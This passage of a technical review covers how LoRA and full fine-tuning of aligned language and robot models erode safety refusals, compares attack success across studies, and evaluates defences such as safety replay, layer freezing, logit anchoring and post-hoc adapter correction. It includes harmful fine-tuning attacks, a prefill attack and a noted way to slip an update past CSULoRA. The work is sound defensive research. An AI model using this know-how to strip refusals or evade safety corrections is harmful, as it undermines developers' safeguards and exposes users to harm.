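Developers can recover the original weights exactly as long as the adapter stays in a separate file. Merging the adapter into the weights makes recovery less exact, because developers often store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. In one such format, bfloat16, a weight of 0.5 plus a change of 0.0015 rounds back to 0.5, and subtracting 0.0015 later gives about 0.498. An error of that size probably does little harm, but an auditor could no longer confirm that the weights match the original. If developers delete the adapter after merging it, they can no longer subtract it.

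A saved copy of the original weights solves both problems. It also allows recovery after full fine-tuning, so recoverability alone is a weak reason to prefer LoRA. The practical advantage is that adapters are small and quick to switch. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that one server can keep the original weights and many adapters in memory and serve them all at once. A developer could run each request through the original model first and switch on the adapter only if the original doesn't refuse. This would keep the original model's refusals, including its over-refusals, but every request it doesn't refuse would need a second pass. It would work only for inputs that the original model can accept.

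### How much LoRA forgets

The best-known evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning comes from Biderman and colleagues, who trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. The table gives their results for rank 256, the highest rank they compared with full fine-tuning. "Skill" is the best score on HumanEval for code and on GSM8K for mathematics. "Retained" is the average score late in training on their three tests of common sense and school science. All scores are proportions of correct answers.

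| Training data | Skill, LoRA | Skill, full | Retained, LoRA | Retained, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.203 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Mathematics questions with answers | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

LoRA retained clearly more ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, but almost no more after training on mathematics. It also learned much less from raw text. After 20 billion tokens of code, the LoRA model was about as good at programming as the fully fine-tuned model was after 4 billion. On mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning passed LoRA's best score within 4 billion tokens.

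A model that changes less will usually forget less, so it is fairer to compare how much each method forgets for the same gain in skill. On raw code, full fine-tuning forgot more at any given HumanEval score. On mathematical web pages, the two methods had roughly the same trade-off until full fine-tuning improved further without more forgetting. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off. LoRA compared best on programming questions, where rank 256 matched full fine-tuning (0.498 against 0.497) and forgot less. The lower ranks normally used did not match full fine-tuning there, and rank 16 reached only 0.358 after four passes through the data.

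Biderman and colleagues also found a likely reason for the gap on raw code. They subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and calculated what rank a matrix would need to reproduce 90% of the variance in the difference. Even at the earliest point they checked, that rank was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. This suggests that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find a good low-rank solution, though one may still exist.

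#### When LoRA learns as much

Thinking Machines later showed that LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning on the smaller datasets typical of later training stages. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA reduced the error about as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept pace at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank. Thinking Machines attribute this to the adapter running out of capacity. They agree with Biderman and colleagues that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on very large datasets.

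In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning, because a reward carries very little information. If each attempt at a problem supplies about one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. On a larger set of problems, the LoRA models also learned to backtrack and check their work, as the fully fine-tuned models did.

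These results suggest that a small adapter can make large changes to behaviour. If training so few parameters can give a model a new way of working through a problem, it can probably also make the model answer requests it used to refuse.

#### When LoRA forgets more

Biderman and colleagues left open whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared models with equal scores on the new task and found that LoRA still generally forgot less. But with some choices of learning rate and of α, the constant that scales the adapter, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, although accuracy on the new task hardly changed.

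They traced the forgetting to a feature of the weights. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into directions, each with a number (its singular value) for how strongly the matrix acts along it. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions nearly all had a close match among the original ones. After LoRA, some matched none. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these "intruder dimensions" and define them by a threshold ε. A direction y in the new matrix is an intruder if

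max cos(y, xᵢ) < ε, taken over every direction xᵢ of the original matrix

They then shrank the singular values of the intruder dimensions in trained models. The models became much better at predicting text like that used in pretraining and lost little accuracy on the new task. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, since the intervention changed nothing else. Intruder dimensions appeared in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but not in a mathematics model trained at rank 2048.

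The finding matters most for a backbone that goes through several training stages. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained models on a sequence of tasks, intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA models tended to forget the earlier tasks more than fully fine-tuned models did. For an aligned backbone, safety training is one of those earlier tasks. However, they measured forgetting in language modelling and task skill, so their results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

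*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider et al., 2025) gives the simplest explanation for such mixed results. Standard LoRA trains the adapter only to reduce error on the new data, so nothing stops the adapter's update BA from interfering with what the pretrained weights W have learned. The paper's method penalizes changes to the adapter weights that matter most to old abilities.

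A model fine-tuned with LoRA can forget a lot. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.4% to 60.2% after one pass through the Dolly instructions with rank-32 adapters. A developer who tested the model only on ARC-Challenge, one of the three tests that Biderman and colleagues used to measure forgetting, would have missed this loss, because accuracy on that test rose from 53.0% to 55.0%.

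### Refusals after harmless LoRA training

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) measured how LoRA training on harmless data affects refusals. They trained Llama-2-chat-7B on commonsense reasoning questions with LoRA and with two variants of it. DoRA also trains the overall size of the weights, and PiSSA starts the adapter from the strongest directions of the original matrix. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the 30% of AdvBench requests held out for testing.

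| Rank | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.8% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 32 | 5.8% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 8.5% | 9.4% | 10.1% |

Every variant gave some harmful answers. The test had only about 156 requests, so a three-point gap is about five answers, too few to show which variant is safest. The rate of harmful answers rises with rank for DoRA and PiSSA but not for plain LoRA.

Li and colleagues also trained four models on the Alpaca instructions. The rates below are for plain LoRA.

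| Model | Before training | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |

At the same rank, training on Alpaca damaged Llama-2-chat-7B at least three times as much as training on the commonsense questions did, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of adapter. Alpaca may be worse because it consists of instructions that the model should follow, which is close to the opposite of refusing. Doubling the rank raised the rate for one model and lowered it for the other three, so a low rank does not reliably protect refusals.

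Low-rank adapters don't have to cause this damage. Li and colleagues designed a version of LoRA to preserve how the model responds to harmful requests. After training on the commonsense data, it kept the rate of harmful responses between 0.0% and 1.4%. Its average accuracy was 62.3 to 65.7%, compared with 59.2 to 62.8% for plain LoRA.

#### What the adapter disturbed

To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors at each layer of the original Llama-2-chat-7B to distinguish harmful requests with safe replies from harmless exchanges. When they applied the same classifiers to the model after LoRA training, accuracy dropped by more than 10% in every layer. They conclude that the adapter changes how the model represents harmful requests, so these requests no longer trigger the refusal mechanism.

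The drop shows that the representation moved, but the adapted model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Training a new classifier on the adapted model would test this. If it works as well as the original did before adaptation, the model still represents the distinction, but differently.

Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that training an adapter on harmless data will disturb the weights that respond most to harmful inputs. They assume that harmless inputs partly activate these weights, so the gradient from harmless data overlaps with them. The conclusion is sensible, but the size of the guaranteed overlap depends on the smallest singular value of a gradient matrix, which can be close to zero. The argument also doesn't establish whether the disturbance will strengthen or weaken refusals, so it can't replace the measurements.

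### Rank and harmful data

Rank does seem to matter when the training data are harmful. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B, an aligned model that accepts images, on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with questions and racially stereotyped answers. They put adapters on every linear layer and varied only the rank. They then asked the model ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, 250 with pictures and 150 without. Another model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question.

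| Rank | Score with pictures | Score with text only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| 256 | 71.4 | – |

The original model scored 1.4 with pictures. These scores are average severity, not attack success rates, and the questions were not harmful requests. The scores measure how far bad behaviour from one narrow subject spread to others. At rank 8, a text-only test would have shown almost nothing wrong with a model that often gave bad answers when given a picture. All the training examples contained a picture, so the adapter may have learned to associate the behaviour with pictures.

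Misalignment rose steadily with rank, but the experiment probably changed the size of the update too. LoRA multiplies BA by α/r. Thinking Machines show that with α fixed, the first update is the same size on average at every rank, because BA is a sum of r similar terms and dividing by r averages them. Gulati and Raval set α equal to r, which cancels the division, and used the same learning rate at every rank. By the same reasoning, the first update at rank 256 would have been about 32 times as large as at rank 8. Repeating the experiment with α fixed would show how much of the rise comes from rank itself.

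They also report that 10% harmful data raised the score to 39.12 ± 1.51. The result for rank 8 with only harmful data is identical, including the error margin. One may be a mistake, so a developer shouldn't rely on the 10% result until someone repeats it.

Gulati and Raval found that ten directions accounted for 60 to 70% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's internal vectors when it gave misaligned answers. They conclude that the harmful behaviour is low-dimensional, which would explain why a low-rank adapter can produce it. But they analysed the fine-tuned model's vectors, not the change from the original model, so some of this concentration may have existed before fine-tuning.

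### Displaced or erased

If LoRA suppresses refusals without erasing them, a developer may be able to restore them easily. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* argues that both LoRA and full fine-tuning leave refusals recoverable in this way. It measures the original and fine-tuned models' errors on each of a set of harmful texts, then calculates how strongly the two models' errors correlate.

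| Model | Harmful texts, LoRA | Harmful texts, full | Dolly, LoRA | Dolly, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.056 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.941 | 0.014 | 0.526 |

The correlations are high for harmful texts and far lower for texts from Dolly, the source of the training data. On texts from other fields, such as medicine and programming, they range from −0.47 to 0.86. The paper's claim that training displaces safety behaviour rests partly on this contrast.

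The evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, because the correlation shows only that the same harmful texts remain relatively hard to predict. It doesn't show that the model still refuses. If training lowered the error on every harmful text by the same amount, the correlation would still be exactly 1, even though the model would have become more likely to produce all of them. A second measure in the paper, which compares the shape of the error around the two sets of weights, gives the opposite ranking of the methods. For harmful texts, the shape differed by 12.79% after LoRA and by only 1.46% in the main example, which appears to use full fine-tuning.

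Attempts to repair safety after fine-tuning provide more convincing evidence. A small update, designed to raise the model's error on harmful text without damaging the new skill, cut the rate of harmful answers after LoRA from 21.4% to 0.0% for Llama-2 and from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1. After full fine-tuning, the same method left rates of 22.5% and 10.5%, respectively. This would be consistent with both kinds of fine-tuning shifting the model away from refusing, and full fine-tuning shifting it further, though the fully fine-tuned models also started with higher rates of harmful answers.

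The repaired models remained easy to attack. In one test, the attacker wrote the first four tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. This attack succeeded 47.4% of the time against the original Llama-3.1, 78.4% after LoRA training and 63.0% after the repair. The repair restored nearly all the ordinary refusals but only about half of the lost resistance to this attack.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning on safety

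It is hard to tell whether LoRA preserves refusals better than full fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports results for both, all as percentages, but from separate experiments.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | None | 0.0 | 43.3 | 37.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | LoRA | 21.4 | 44.4 | 32.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | Full | 52.0 | 21.4 | 33.2 |
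| Llama-3.1 8B | None | 1.4 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | LoRA | 25.5 | 51.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Full | 42.0 | 51.6 | 36.9 |

LoRA looks much safer in both models, but the Llama-2 comparison is unfair. The fully fine-tuned model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test with mostly four-option questions, halved to 21.4%, which is below chance. Full fine-tuning had apparently damaged the whole model, including its ability to refuse, perhaps because the settings were poorly chosen.

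The Llama-3.1 result is better evidence because LoRA and full fine-tuning led to similar general scores, yet the LoRA model gave harmful answers 16.5 points less often. But the LoRA models may have learned less of the new task than the fully trained model, since their adapters covered only two of the seven kinds of weight matrix. The paper reports the error on Dolly only for the LoRA models, so readers can't compare how well the two methods learned the task.

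One comparison across studies, however, shows higher attack success with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. After Kim and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, attack success on AdvBench was 18.46%, or 8.08% with tuned settings. Li and colleagues reported 23.7% and 31.7% for LoRA with the same model and data. The judges and settings differed, so this doesn't show that LoRA is worse, but it does suggest that training settings can matter as much as the choice between the two methods.

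*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) cites Qi and colleagues' 2023 study among those that found safety loss under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. That is good reason to test for harm after either one, but it doesn't show which does less harm at the same level of skill.

None of these comparisons trains one aligned model with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data, brings both versions to the same score on the new task, and then counts refusals. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two training methods carefully, but for a classifier that recognises unsafe prompts. It used 15 random seeds for each method and an equivalence margin of two percentage points. The first comparison was inconclusive. After learning rates were selected on separate data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which counted as equivalent. In a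 study of refusals that skipped this tuning, the effect of a bad learning rate could easily be mistaken for a difference between methods.

Some papers, including *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), compare LoRA with full fine-tuning for adding safety to a model. Their results aren't evidence that an aligned model will keep refusing harmful requests after LoRA training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* warns against confusing using LoRA to add safety to a reasoning model, which it studies, with using LoRA to teach new skills to an already aligned model.

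### When to choose LoRA and how to set its rank

LoRA suits a training stage that has a modest amount of data and teaches a skill not too far from what the backbone can already do, such as following a company's format, answering questions in a known field or improving at mathematics through rewards. It also works well when one server has to offer several specialised versions of a model, or when only some requests need the new skill. It is a poor choice for learning from billions of tokens of raw text. LoRA does not protect the model from harmful examples in the data, so the developer has to filter them out as carefully as for full fine-tuning.

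The right rank depends on the new task. For reinforcement learning, a developer can start with a very low rank. For supervised training, rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning on the mathematics questions that Biderman and colleagues used, but the programming questions needed rank 256. A developer can choose between two ranks by training briefly at each and keeping the lower one unless its error starts falling more slowly than the higher one's. Adapters should cover the feedforward matrices as well as the attention matrices, because both Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention alone learned less. Thinking Machines found this even when the number of parameters was about equal.

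The learning rate needs more care than the rank. LoRA usually learns best at about ten times the rate used for full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest rate that keeps training stable. That advice is risky for an aligned model. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that settings with nearly identical task accuracy could differ greatly in forgetting, so a developer should train at several rates, discard those that miss the new task's target, and choose among the rest by attack success and over-refusal. Large batches helped preserve refusals in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but they may hurt training more with LoRA, since Thinking Machines found that it sometimes tolerates them less well than full fine-tuning does.

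A developer who plans several stages should, where possible, train a separate adapter for each stage from the same aligned backbone instead of merging one adapter and training the next on top. This avoids building up intruder dimensions and lets the developer remove each adapter on its own. It works only if no request needs two of the new skills at once. Otherwise, the developer has to test refusals with both adapters on, because adapters that are safe separately may not be safe together.

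## Unfreezing the backbone with safeguards

Harmless data and a low LoRA rank don't reliably preserve an aligned model's refusals, so a developer who has to let the backbone change needs another safeguard. Some safeguards act during training by adding examples of the old behaviour, freezing the weights that seem to matter most for safety, or blocking part of the error signal. Others correct the update after training ends. How well these safeguards work depends heavily on how many harmful examples the new data contain.

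### Replaying refusals

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusals as a problem of continual learning, in which one model is trained on a series of tasks without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. Safety training is the first task, and training on a customer's data is the second.

The researchers started from the base version of Llama-2-7B and did the safety training themselves, with 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that resemble them. They then used rank-8 LoRA to teach the model to solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K), program in Python or classify film reviews (SST2). Methods that replay safety data could use stored examples equal to 5% of the new data, or 250 examples for mathematics.

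The most reliable method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before the new stage begins, the developer runs the aligned model on the stored examples and saves its logits, the scores it gives every possible next token. Training then minimises

L = L_new + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here x is a stored harmful request, z the saved logits and f(x) the current model's logits. Ordinary replay trains only on the text of a refusal, while DER also preserves the relative probabilities the aligned model assigned to each word and its alternatives. A developer who downloads an aligned model without its safety data could still use DER by collecting harmful requests and recording the original model's refusals.

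A-GEM uses the stored examples differently. It computes the safety gradient on them and, if the new task's gradient opposes it, removes the opposing part:

g = g_new − (g_new · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

In the two-weight case with g_safe = (1, 2) and g_new = (3, −2), the corrected gradient is (3.2, −1.6). To first order, a step along it leaves the safety error unchanged and keeps about 98% of the progress on the new task. Freezing the second weight kept only about 70%.

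Two other methods store no safety examples during the new stage. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's final internal vectors on the new data close to those of the aligned model. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for safety.

The table shows attack success, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the mathematics score after training on harmless data. SafeInstr is ordinary replay, and SafeLoRA corrects the adapter's update.

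| Method | Mathematics, harmless data | Mathematics, 10% harmful | Programming, harmless data | Programming, 10% harmful | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 66.0% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 86.9% | 24.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 22.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | – | 8.7% | – | 23.8% |
| SafeInstr | – | 5.8% | – | 7.2% | – |
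| SafeLoRA | – | 24.4% | – | 35.5% | – |

DER almost eliminated the loss of safety on harmless data, but it lowered the mathematics score by 2.8 points and the scores on the other two tasks by less. Attack success remained low, at 4.8%, when harmful examples made up 30% of the mathematics data. A-GEM did much worse once the data contained harmful examples, which Alssum and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of projecting gradients when two objectives contradict each other.

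LwF's attack success rates for harmless data and for 10% harmful data are identical on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error and the results need checking. At 20% harmful data, its rate on mathematics jumped to 55.6%.

Replay can work with few stored examples. With DER, cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised attack success after training on mathematics with 10% harmful data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER also worked on other models, reducing attack success after mathematics training from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B.

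The main drawback was over-refusal. After mathematics training with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% for plain LoRA. Plain LoRA's figure was low because that model answered nearly everything. DER's stored examples were all harmful requests with refusals, so a developer should probably also replay harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, as Alssum and colleagues did in the original safety training.

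These results come from text tasks, low-rank adapters and a model with fairly light safety training. Full fine-tuning on images or robot data might need more replay. The replayed requests should also cover every kind of input the model accepts. When Lee, Kim and colleagues mixed safety examples with pictures into image training, the examples did little to help the model refuse harmful text requests.

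#### Preserving the words of a refusal

A developer with no safety examples can instead try to preserve how the model begins a refusal. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) chose the words "I", "cannot" and "can't", which are common in refusals. At each position in the new training data, their method penalises the squared difference between the original and adapted models' logits for these words.

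When Llama-2-chat-7B was trained on the Alpaca instructions, preserving only the logits of the token "I" reduced the harmful response rate of plain LoRA from 23.7% to 2.9% at rank 16 and from 31.7% to 0.0% at rank 32. When the training data was only 100 harmful examples, the method reduced the rate from 62.3% to 0.0%.

The second result is less impressive than it looks because Bach and Tran generally use a stronger penalty when they know the data are risky, and a strong enough penalty could protect refusals simply by preventing the model from learning. That loss of learning can't be measured on a dataset with no useful task. On harmless commonsense questions, with a weak penalty and rank 16, the method scored 67.8%, against 66.8% for plain LoRA. The method therefore seems practical for data that the developer has already screened. For data from unknown customers, the developer would have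 to choose the strength of the penalty without knowing what risks the data posed.

### Freezing the parts that matter for safety

Freezing only some layers requires no safety data during training and reduces computation, but it is difficult to know which layers to freeze. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to find them and identified layers 6 to 14 as the "safety layers" of Llama-2.

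They first gave a model pairs of requests and compared its internal vectors at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer. Some pairs had two harmless requests, while others had one harmless and one harmful. In the early layers, the vectors within a pair were about equally similar for both kinds of pair. From a middle layer on, the vectors in mixed pairs became less similar than those in harmless pairs, and this gap widened before levelling off. The layers where the gap grew fastest gave a first estimate of the safety layers.

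Li and colleagues then multiplied the weights in candidate ranges of layers by a constant close to 1 and watched how refusals changed. For example, scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 reduced the number of harmful requests it was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. They also used changes in over-refusal to set the boundaries more precisely. They then froze the chosen layers and fine-tuned the rest. They report that this largely preserved refusals, whether the fine-tuning data was harmless or potentially harmful, and that freezing other layers did not.

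*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) studied individual neurons and identified small parts of a model that were critical for safety. Removing them raised attack success from 0 to over 90%, with little effect on general usefulness. Yet freezing them during harmful fine-tuning protected the model only against minor changes. The paper suggests that training may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism, so freezing the parts needed for refusals may not preserve those refusals when the rest of the model changes.

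#### A test with harmful examples

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on whole layers. They used LoRA to train six aligned models on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then ran each damaged model alongside its original and replaced the damaged model's internal state at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned once they made the replacement at about layer 15 of 32.

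That result seemed to identify which layers to protect. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training on the upper layers with 100 harmful examples. The model then refused 0 to 1% of harmful requests, down from 92 to 96% before the attack. Refusals now returned only when the researchers replaced the state at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved above the frozen layers.

The other five models also stopped refusing almost entirely. Freezing the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published did not prevent this. Across the four models with published ranges, refusal after the attack was between 0 and 19%, no better than when Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers elsewhere.

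The two studies also disagree about what safety training adds. Li and colleagues found no gap between harmful and harmless requests in models that had only been pretrained, and concluded that alignment creates the ability to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of three such models and found that they separated the two kinds of request almost as well as classifiers trained on aligned models. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares whole vectors and can miss a distinction that lies along one direction. If the ability to recognise harm comes largely from pretraining, freezing the layers that recognise it won't protect the later step that turns recognition into a refusal.

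Freezing helped when there were few harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing harmful requests after training on 10 harmful examples but largely stopped after 25. When 5% of the examples in a mixed set were harmful, the partly frozen model refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests and still learned the new task. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8 to 14% of those requests.

Those percentages refer to sets of about 100 examples, so 5% means five harmful ones. In a dataset of 20,000, the same share would be 1,000 harmful examples. The harmless data might dilute their effect, but these results don't show that freezing would keep the model safe with that many. A developer should estimate the number of harmful examples as well as their share.

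Even after the attack with 100 examples, freezing changed the content of some answers. It lowered the share of OLMo-2-13B's answers that the Llama-Guard classifier labeled unsafe from 89–95% to 23–63%. Across the six models, many answers contained no explicit refusal but were judged safe, and about two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing reduced harm for some models but wasn't dependable protection.

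Partial freezing is therefore reasonable for screened data that may contain a few mistakes, provided the new task doesn't require changes to the frozen layers. It should not be the main defence when customers choose their own training data.

### Blocking gradients in robot models

A robot model often has to change the very layers that a developer would like to protect. Knowledge insulation, the method of Driess and colleagues, lets the backbone change but shields it from the action expert's errors. The expert reads the backbone through attention. Its tokens have queries Qₐ, keys Kₐ and values Vₐ, and the backbone supplies keys K_b and values V_b. The method applies a stop-gradient, sg, to the backbone's part:

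output = softmax(Qₐ · [sg(K_b), Kₐ]ᵀ) · [sg(V_b), Vₐ]

Driess and colleagues consider it essential to this design to train the backbone on discrete action tokens. In their tests, freezing the backbone led to 0% performance.

With ordinary training, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of rubbish instead, while the insulated model followed the command. On a table-clearing task, the ordinary model needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Training on both kinds of action adds about 20% more computation, but the faster learning saved more than that.

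The stop-gradient accounts for only part of the benefit. In some tests, models without it followed language well if they were also trained on ordinary image-and-text data. On another set of real-robot tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and the ordinary one 0.49 ± 0.09, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

A re-implementation by another group did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) added knowledge insulation and image-and-text data to a robot model with a 0.5-billion-parameter backbone. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the instructions, objects and positions seen in training, the model succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 61.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 43.1% with the backbone frozen. This doesn't refute the original result, because the backbone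 was small, the action module was different and the group was testing a method of its own, but it shows that developers can't expect the same benefit from every robot model.

Dalal and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original backbone and penalise differences between its internal vectors and those of the backbone being trained, at every layer. This raised the success rate on LIBERO-PRO from 61.0% to 68.1%. Also teaching the backbone to name the direction of each movement raised it to 71.9%.

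They also measured forgetting directly, by testing the backbone on questions about pictures. Ordinary robot training cut its accuracy by 94% within 10,000 steps, even with LoRA adapters. The full method kept roughly 65% of the original accuracy. Anchoring needs no extra data, but the developer has to run a second copy of the backbone throughout training.

#### Protecting the backbone before the final stage

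*Beyond Data Scaling* trains VLAct, a robot backbone, on data from many robots with captions mixed in, while keeping the image encoder and lower language layers frozen. The caption loss has half the weight of the action loss. For the final stage on a particular robot task, the developer drops the captions, attaches a new action module and unfreezes the whole model.

| Weights frozen during the first robot stage | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin 2.0 |
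|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 77.1% |
| Image encoder | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Image encoder and lower half of the language model | 82.6% | 80.5% |

Most of the gain came from freezing the image encoder. Also freezing the lower language layers added a little over one point on each benchmark after the final stage. This is encouraging for capability, since the early freezing gave the model a better starting point. But once everything is unfrozen and the captions are dropped, nothing in the recipe prevents the final stage from weakening refusals.

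These robot results cover knowledge, task success and instruction following. VLAct scored 63.2% in the "Safety" category of the VLA-Arena benchmark, but that figure is the share of tasks it completed and doesn't show whether a robot would refuse a harmful command. Better instruction following could make a robot more dangerous, because a model that no longer refuses harmful instructions will carry them out more accurately.

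Both recipes already mix ordinary image-and-text examples into robot training, so a developer could add examples of refusals to that mixture. VLAct's final stage would need these examples too. The action module also needs a safe response, such as keeping the arm still, because a refusal in words doesn't necessarily stop a separate network from producing a movement.

### Correcting the update afterwards

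A developer may receive an adapter that someone else trained, or discover the loss of safety only after training. SafeLoRA and CSULoRA change the finished adapter without further training. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes and compares both methods.

Both start by subtracting the weights of the base model from those of its aligned version:

V = W_aligned − W_base

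The directions in which V is largest are an estimate of the changes that made the model safe. SafeLoRA uses a threshold to select parts of the adapter, then projects those parts onto these directions, which removes everything outside the directions. This can also remove what the model learned about the new task.

CSULoRA (Closest Safe Update LoRA) reduces the outside parts instead of deleting them. A weight matrix has input and output directions, so the method splits each update into four blocks: one inside the estimated safety directions on both sides, two inside on only one side, and one outside on both. It keeps the first block unchanged. For each of the others, it looks for a replacement X that stays close to the original block D but isn't too large, by minimising

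½‖X − D‖² + ½λ‖X‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives X = D/(1 + λ). The penalty λ depends on each block's energy, the sum of its squared entries:

λ = E_block / E_ref, where E_ref = E_aligned + β · E_total

Suppose the aligned block has energy 1, another block has energy 4, and the remaining two have energy 0. With β = 0.05, the value used in the paper, E_ref = 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25 and λ = 4 / 1.25 = 3.2. CSULoRA then multiplies the block with energy 4 by 1/(1 + 3.2), or about 0.24, shrinking it by roughly three quarters.

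If the other block had an energy of only 0.1, the factor would be about 0.91, and nearly all of the block would remain. The method therefore removes dominant changes outside the estimated safety directions but leaves small ones almost untouched, so a small harmful change could survive.

The formula also treats movement forwards and backwards along the safety directions the same way. An update that partly subtracts V would move the aligned model back towards its unsafe base version, but CSULoRA would keep it in full because it lies within the protected directions. An attacker who knows the method might exploit this, so low attack success after ordinary training isn't evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks.

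#### How well the corrections worked

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small aligned models on 20,000 examples, of which 1,000 were unsafe. The useful examples taught the models to follow instructions with several constraints. "Score" is average accuracy at following such instructions. The other methods they compared included SaLoRA, the version of LoRA designed to preserve responses to harmful requests, and RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights.

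| Method | Llama-3.2-3B attack success | Llama-3.2-3B score | Gemma 3 4B attack success | Gemma 3 4B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Plain LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both models and kept more than half of Llama's improvement on the new task. SafeLoRA worked well on Gemma but not at all on Llama. Its results in other studies also vary. With 10% harmful data, Alssum and colleagues found that SafeLoRA cut attack success from 76.7% to 24.4% after mathematics training, but only from 78.3% to 72.4% after training on film reviews. A correction that works on one model or task may not work on another.

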